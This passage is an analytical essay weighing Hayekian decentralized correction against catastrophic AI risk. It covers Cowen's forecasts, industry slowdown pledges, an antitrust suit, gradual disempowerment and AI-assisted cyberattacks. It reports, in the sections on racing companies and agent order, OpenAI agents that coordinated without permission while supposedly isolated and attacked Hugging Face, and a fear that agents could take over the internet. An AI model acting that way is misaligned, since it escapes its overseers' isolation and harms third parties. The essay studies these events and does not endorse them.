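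Hayek's own doubts about forecasting were less sweeping. In his 1974 Nobel lecture he distinguished predicting particular events, which he thought mostly impossible in a complex order, from predicting general patterns. An economist can predict that a price cap on bread will cause shortages, for example, but not which shops will run out. Some worries about AI are also predictions of general patterns. Mowshowitz argues that someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen that the peoples who mastered industry would dominate the rest, without foreseeing any particular machine. He thinks it equally predictable that AI much more capable than people would take control of the future from them. Mowshowitz may be wrong, but Gutenberg's failure to foresee the effects of printing doesn't show that this prediction is mistaken.

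### What Cowen told Patel

Cowen's predictions in the interview are mostly about patterns too. Patel was interviewing him about his book *GOAT*, in which Hayek is a candidate for the greatest economist of all time. Patel asked what Hayek would have thought of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Cowen said that Hayekians at George Mason, led by Don Lavoie, had worked on such questions in the 1980s, and recalled that Hayek had found them very interesting.

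Cowen predicted that AI agents would create markets, and eventually currencies, on their own. They might start with Bitcoin and digital tokens that record ownership. He expected this sector to begin as a very small share of the economy and grow, showing that Hayek was right about how decentralized systems evolve.

Patel expected AI agents to keep a separate economy, because they can deal with one another much faster than with people. Cowen expected the AI and human economies to merge. If he wanted a proofreader, he would tell his AI assistant to hire and pay another AI, and then forget about it. Other people would have assistants too, so dealing with humans would also become easier. People who were good at delegating to AI would do far better than those who were not.

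Cowen did not find growth of 10 per cent a year for decades plausible, and he added that such figures lose their meaning as the goods themselves change. Someone with $50,000 to spend would have to think about whether to buy from today's catalogue or from a Sears catalogue of 1905, when everything was far cheaper but most of it was not what people now want. That the choice takes thought shows how little a single growth figure can convey. He expected AI to bring back the pace of change of the early twentieth century, with visibly faster productivity growth and a lot of disrupted institutions.

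Cowen had two reasons for expecting no more than that. Human habits, law and regulation would hold AI back, however intelligent it became, and some problems might have no answer for it to find. He doubted that, once models reached about "GPT-5.5", developers could get one to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics just by making it more intelligent.

Cowen thinks markets get people through to the next day without a loss of wealth, and the failures disappear along the way, but he doesn't think markets compute the best use of everything. He also described a case in which the Hayekian argument fails. The price of a vaccine reflects what one more dose is worth to a buyer, not how much a country would lose if its supplier cut it off completely, as could happen to buyers at the back of the queue for Indian vaccines during the pandemic. The tin users in Hayek's essay don't face this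 problem because they only have to manage with somewhat less tin.

### Free markets under a dominant power

One of Mowshowitz's two objections to the interview is that Cowen describes self-interested AIs competing for business but does not ask where the competition leads. Mowshowitz argues that if people keep handing resources to whichever agents do best, Cowen needs to explain why people would go on doing well.

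Cowen told Patel that relative safety has historically come from a dominant power that behaved tolerably well, and that he wants the United States, Britain and some other countries to dominate AI. He called this "a deeply fraught proposition", pointing to his own government's long history of killing and enslaving people, and said that control over AI might make it worse. Mowshowitz replies that a country can't dominate AI if anyone in the world can download the best models. He says the government or a few companies would have to control those models, and someone would have to monitor who was using large amounts of computing power.

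Cowen could answer that the United States led the world for decades while running a market economy at home. But it led mostly by selling products to foreigners. Keeping the best AI from rivals requires export controls, which were probably the basis of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The race with China is Cowen's main reason for not slowing down, but it also gives officials a reason to take the kind of discretionary power that Chilson and Thierer warn about.

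### "We Must Act Now"

In March 2026 Cowen still opposed slowing down AI. His column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", listed on The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page, warns that America's enemies will not slow down AI even if the US government is tempted to.

In July Cowen signed a statement that surprised some of his allies. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers backed it at its release, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reported that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that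 steer AI towards complementing people. The statement is about economic change, such as job losses, and does not mention extinction.

Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, suggested respecting every signatory a little less and asked how Cowen could have signed. A friend had also asked the economist Noah Smith to sign. Smith opened his Noahpinion post on the subject with the "Politician's Fallacy", the argument that we must do something, this is something, and therefore we must do this.

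In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Mani Basharzad (2026) criticizes the signatories on Hayekian grounds. He notes that they hedge the statement's predictions with the word "could", and he quotes the economist John Cochrane's remark that AI is everywhere except in the productivity and labour statistics. Hayek warned in his Nobel lecture that students of society should fear popular approval, and Basharzad thinks a near-consensus for urgent action should make economists more sceptical. He asks which market failure calls for immediate regulation, and he would do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

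That rule works for harms that arrive slowly enough for people to notice and respond. Anton Korinek, an organizer of the statement who is on leave at Anthropic, doubts that AI will move that slowly. He says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give them only a few years. Cochrane fears that policymakers will act before they have any idea what they are doing, while Korinek fears that they will wait for certainty and act too late. Since both assume that the future is hard to foresee, the choice between their views depends more on how quickly harm would come and whether people could undo it.

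Signing the statement did not commit Cowen to licences or a pause, since courts and general rules are institutions too. The statement fits less well with his forecasts. In 2024 he expected something like a repeat of the early twentieth century, and two years later he signed a warning that change could be larger and much faster than in the Industrial Revolution. He did not contradict himself, because the warning was only about what could happen, but he seems to take very rapid change more seriously than he did in 2024.

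### Betting on disaster

Cowen has also challenged people who fear AI to bet money on their fears. In the Patel interview he asked whether pessimists were "short the market", meaning they held investments that gain when prices fall. In August 2026 Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) urged them to buy puts, which are options that pay off when prices drop. Cowen argues that someone who owns shares can be totally wrong about the world and still earn a normal return, so only bets against the market reveal what a person believes. Some people reply that markets are bad at pricing remote risks, but he says that would give them even more reason to buy the puts.

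Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia shares, which paid off, and some recommend large bets on a rapid rise in the stock market. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this brings some chance of extinction, and the first belief matters far more to an investor. The people who disagree with them about the market think AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

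Suppose an investor sees a 90 per cent chance of a long boom and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Her puts would expire worthless in a boom, and nobody would be left to pay her after extinction. Even if her fear is sincere, she has no reason to buy them unless she expects fear to spread through the market before extinction and before her options expire. Cowen's own fears also fail the test of market prices. He worries that nuclear weapons might one day cost $50,000, but when Patel asked where that showed up in asset prices, he replied that an index of market volatility would go up at some point, but probably not soon.

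### The predictions in late 2026

AI development is more concentrated than the phrase "decentralized adaptation" suggests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash. The race is close. In November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and three points behind it on another. Both companies are American, as is Google, and open-weight models still trail these companies' best models. So far the United States has the lead Cowen hoped for, but very few firms hold it.

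Cowen was right to doubt that AI would quickly raise growth to 10 per cent, but the visible rise in productivity growth he expected has not appeared either. The chief economist of Apollo Global, an asset manager, still saw no sign of it in October 2026, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Cowen gave no date for the rise, and growth may still pick up. His doubts about smarter models look weaker. OpenAI's models have passed version 5.5, and Mowshowitz, who calls the pace of progress "scary fast", thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, though they might not. Cowen also set no date for the agents' currencies and expected a tiny market at first, so it is hard to say what would count against that prediction.

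Cowen's best prediction was about the government. He told Patel that Washington would do little about AI until an incident made headlines, as the fall of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had, and would then overreact. No public scandal preceded the order against Anthropic, but the government moved abruptly from voluntary testing to compulsion, much as he described. Mowshowitz had already pointed out that this forecast is hard to reconcile with opposing any action beforehand, since doing nothing leads a country to overreact later.

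Cowen also told Patel that he might think very differently if international cooperation were a real possibility. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. By Parekh's account, neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal, so Cowen's pessimism about governments held even though the company heads had agreed.

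## Whether decentralized correction works for catastrophic AI risk

If governments will not manage AI, as Cowen expects, much depends on the third premise, that decentralized actors find and correct errors better than a central body does. The premise is sound for ordinary products. When a bank's chatbot misquotes a mortgage rate, a customer complains, the bank pays, and other banks check their own chatbots. Nobody has to foresee the mistake or order the repair. Critics can accept this and still doubt that decentralized correction would work for the worst mistakes.

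### Errors that nobody survives

Trial and error works only if someone survives the error to learn from it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. The balls drawn so far have all been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

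Nuclear weapons need materials that few states can make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found a way to make them at home. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom concludes that a world that discovered a technology this dangerous could survive only with far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He admits that these carry their own dangers, such as tyranny, and he doesn't claim to know that such a technology is possible.

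The economist Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) responds to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper. Hanson doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. One of Bostrom's examples supports the warning. In 1954 American weapons scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium in it would stay inert, and the fallout reached islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. The scientists worked for a well-funded central authority, but secrecy kept most outside physicists from checking their calculations.

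### Twenty developers or one controller

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone. The chance that all of them avoid it is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so the total risk is about 18 per cent. A single controller is safer only if its own risk is below 18 per cent.

A controller as careful as one of the developers would pass this test easily. But it might be less careful, since it would have no rivals to point out its mistakes. Regulatory capture or a hasty order like the one in June 2026 could also make it less safe. Rivals' scrutiny might make each of the 20 developers safer, but to match a controller with a 1 per cent risk, it would have to cut each developer's risk about twentyfold, to 0.05 per cent. Outsiders can examine a released model, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable, but they can do little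 about an accident during training.

Whether decentralized correction works depends on whether people can recover from the harm. Suppose each developer serves a twentieth of all customers and a failure hurts only that developer's customers.

| Arrangement | A failure harms everyone for good | A failure harms only that developer's customers, who recover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 developers with independent risks | 18% chance of catastrophe | 18% chance of some failure, usually affecting 5% of customers |
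| 20 developers whose whole risk is one shared flaw | 1% chance of catastrophe | 1% chance that all customers suffer at once |
| One controller with a 1% risk | 1% chance of catastrophe | 1% chance that all customers suffer at once |

In the right-hand column, the average customer faces a 1 per cent risk under every arrangement. Independent developers still do better, because when one fails the other 19 can keep working and learn from the failure.

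Correlation between the developers' risks is bad when harms are recoverable, because everyone may fail together, but it lowers the total risk of catastrophe, because the failures overlap. This removes much of the controller's advantage. If half of each developer's risk came from a shared flaw, the total risk of catastrophe would be about 10 per cent. Frontier laboratories use similar methods, so their risks are probably correlated, though nobody knows how strongly.

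### Companies in a race

A developer that could find its own errors might still not take the time to look. Suppose a company could test a model for three more months, at a cost of $10 billion in sales lost to rivals. Releasing it now adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. But a company worth $900 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $9 billion, and it does better to release now. The rest of the expected loss is an externality that falls on other people. Of the policies on offer, liability best fits the spontaneous-order argument, but it can't fully correct this externality because no court can collect more than the company has.

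Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. By September he had decided that this was no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has made progress much faster since roughly the summer. The second is a July incident that alarmed him, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

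Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk. This is itself an argument for trial and error, since he wants more time to learn from small failures before a large one becomes possible.

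His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Agents misbehaved in July, and in September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A defender of decentralized adaptation can point out that no authority ordered the laboratories to do this. But endorsing a slower pace is easy. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare discusses one leading company's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably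 did the same. That condition makes sense for a company in a race, but somebody has to do the verifying. Amodei also wrote that progress would still seem fast, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anyone has slowed down.

### Voluntary order, cartel or request for control

The plan combines all three. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is decentralized, and other companies may copy it because customers or insurers prefer developers that admit them. Amodei also calls on governments to require every frontier company to admit evaluators, which would be a general rule like compulsory audits. An agreement among rivals to limit the rate of progress looks like a cartel, since they would be promising to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition.

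*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued on 18 September, claiming that the companies broke antitrust law and that slower development reduces the value of a paid subscription. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears that AI "could kill us all", but he thinks private agreements between profit-making companies will make that more likely. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

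Ordinary cartels raise prices to benefit their members. This one might instead reduce a danger to outsiders, as an agreement among factories to stop polluting a river would. But its members would decide for themselves how much slowing is enough, and a slower race could also save them money and protect their lead. The plaintiffs' distinction is therefore a good one, and Hayek could have accepted it, because a private agreement can favour the companies that wrote it, whereas a law made in public binds newcomers and incumbents alike.

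Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' safety talks, or at least to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the work did not have to wait for an exemption or a law. In June Amodei had gone further, saying that the government should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He was asking for central control, even if the test for blocking a model were narrow.

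Huamani adds that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an antitrust exemption. The slowdown therefore depends on voluntary statements that a court might find illegal. The Lawfare article argues that doubt about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that policymakers could provide clearer protection. A published list of permitted safety talks would be a modest general rule that would not require officials to judge any particular model.

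### When nobody needs people's work

Markets have served people partly because employers needed workers, and governments have listened to them partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence. People could then gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Each step could be sensible for whoever took it, as when a firm replaces its accounts department with AI. The losses could also reinforce one another, because AI owners could use their wealth to shape the law.

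Hayek's tin example shows why the price system would not prevent this. Prices reflect what buyers are able to pay. Suppose people accounted for only a tenth of all spending and AI-run companies did the rest, mostly buying chips and electricity from one another. Prices would still coordinate everyone's plans very efficiently, but the companies might outbid families for land and electricity. People normally use their influence as customers, workers and voters to correct such errors, but here they would be losing that influence.

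The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every job better, because computing time spent on work like bookkeeping would be unavailable for something more valuable. This argument depends on computing power staying scarce, and Smith acknowledged that AI might compete with people for energy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The criticism has force because people who see their jobs disappearing can vote, strike or block construction long before their influence runs out. According to Axios, Amodei already regards public opposition to new data centres as largely an outlet for economic anxieties about AI. But such correction works only if people act while employers and politicians still need them.

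Kulveit and colleagues recommend more research, international coordination and comprehensive regulation. However, their argument applies to governments too. A state that taxed a few AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens' cooperation much less than states do today, so giving it more power over AI could speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Order among AI agents

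Cowen expects AI agents to develop their own markets. An order among agents could run smoothly without benefiting people. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in August 2026 the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

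No person planned this cooperation, so it resembles the emergent orders in Chilson's book. But it lacked the conditions that make a spontaneous order beneficial, above all general rules that the participants obey. A baker in a market has to offer something customers want, because the law stops her from taking their money. The agents obeyed no such rule, so they didn't have to offer Hugging Face anything.

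A Hayekian can fairly reply that this happened during one company's tests, and that a company is a made order. Hayek would not have expected good results from traders who could ignore property rights. On this view, lawmakers should hold owners liable for what their agents do and let agents with different owners check one another. For instance, a supplier's agent that received a fraudulent order could refuse it and report the sender.

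Decentralized correction is a reasonable plan for independent agents, but copies of one model are likely to have more in common than strangers in a market do. If a million trading agents ran on three models, they might provide only about three independent checks, and a flaw in one model could affect hundreds of thousands of agents at once.

### Cyberattacks and the defenders

The best recent evidence on decentralized correction comes from computer security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These tools work faster and more thoroughly than people, but they exploit no new kinds of weakness.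 The agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This supports the third premise for recoverable harms. Thousands of organizations can fix their own systems without waiting for permission, and a software maker can send one repair to millions of machines overnight. AI also helps with repairs. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the programmers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC plays a central role, but mostly as an adviser that gathers reports from many victims and publishes what it learns.

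Horne also said that organizations had tolerated the underlying weaknesses for far too long. Decentralized correction had been available for years, since people knew how to fix these weaknesses, often at modest cost, but many organizations left them in place until attacks became more likely. Part of the reason is another externality, since a firm that loses its customers' data doesn't bear all of their losses.

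The autumn attacks don't show whether decentralized correction would work for a catastrophe, because victims could recover from them. Preventing nearly all attacks is a good result when the rest cost money, but a poor one if a single success could kill millions. The attacks were also easy to detect, and the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the agency told organizations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. Biology is harder to defend than software because nobody can update millions of human bodies overnight against a new virus.

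### Buterin's defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make more errors survivable. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves more than technologies that help them do harm, and preferring defences that need no central operator. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow the spread of any airborne virus, including one nobody had foreseen. Buterin hopes to move dangers from the permanent harm column of the table above to the recoverable harm column.

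This is an attractive middle position because it prepares for mistakes without requiring anyone to predict them. Its main difficulty is that attackers can also use many defensive tools. According to the NCSC, the hacking software behind the autumn attacks was meant for testing defences. Funding is another difficulty, because defensive projects also protect people who don't pay for them. Clean air in an office, for example, protects its visitors' families, and Buterin doubts that maximizing profit will direct enough money to such projects. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* adds that the plan relies on builders choosing only technologies that meet its criteria, and on later generations continuing to approve of that choice, even though incentives tend to shape culture.

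Coinlive reports that, besides defence, Buterin proposes legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a way to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. He suggested using the pause only if liability proved too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The pause would have the form of a general rule, but some international body would have to decide when the moment had come, relying on the kind of forecast that Cowen thinks nobody can make.
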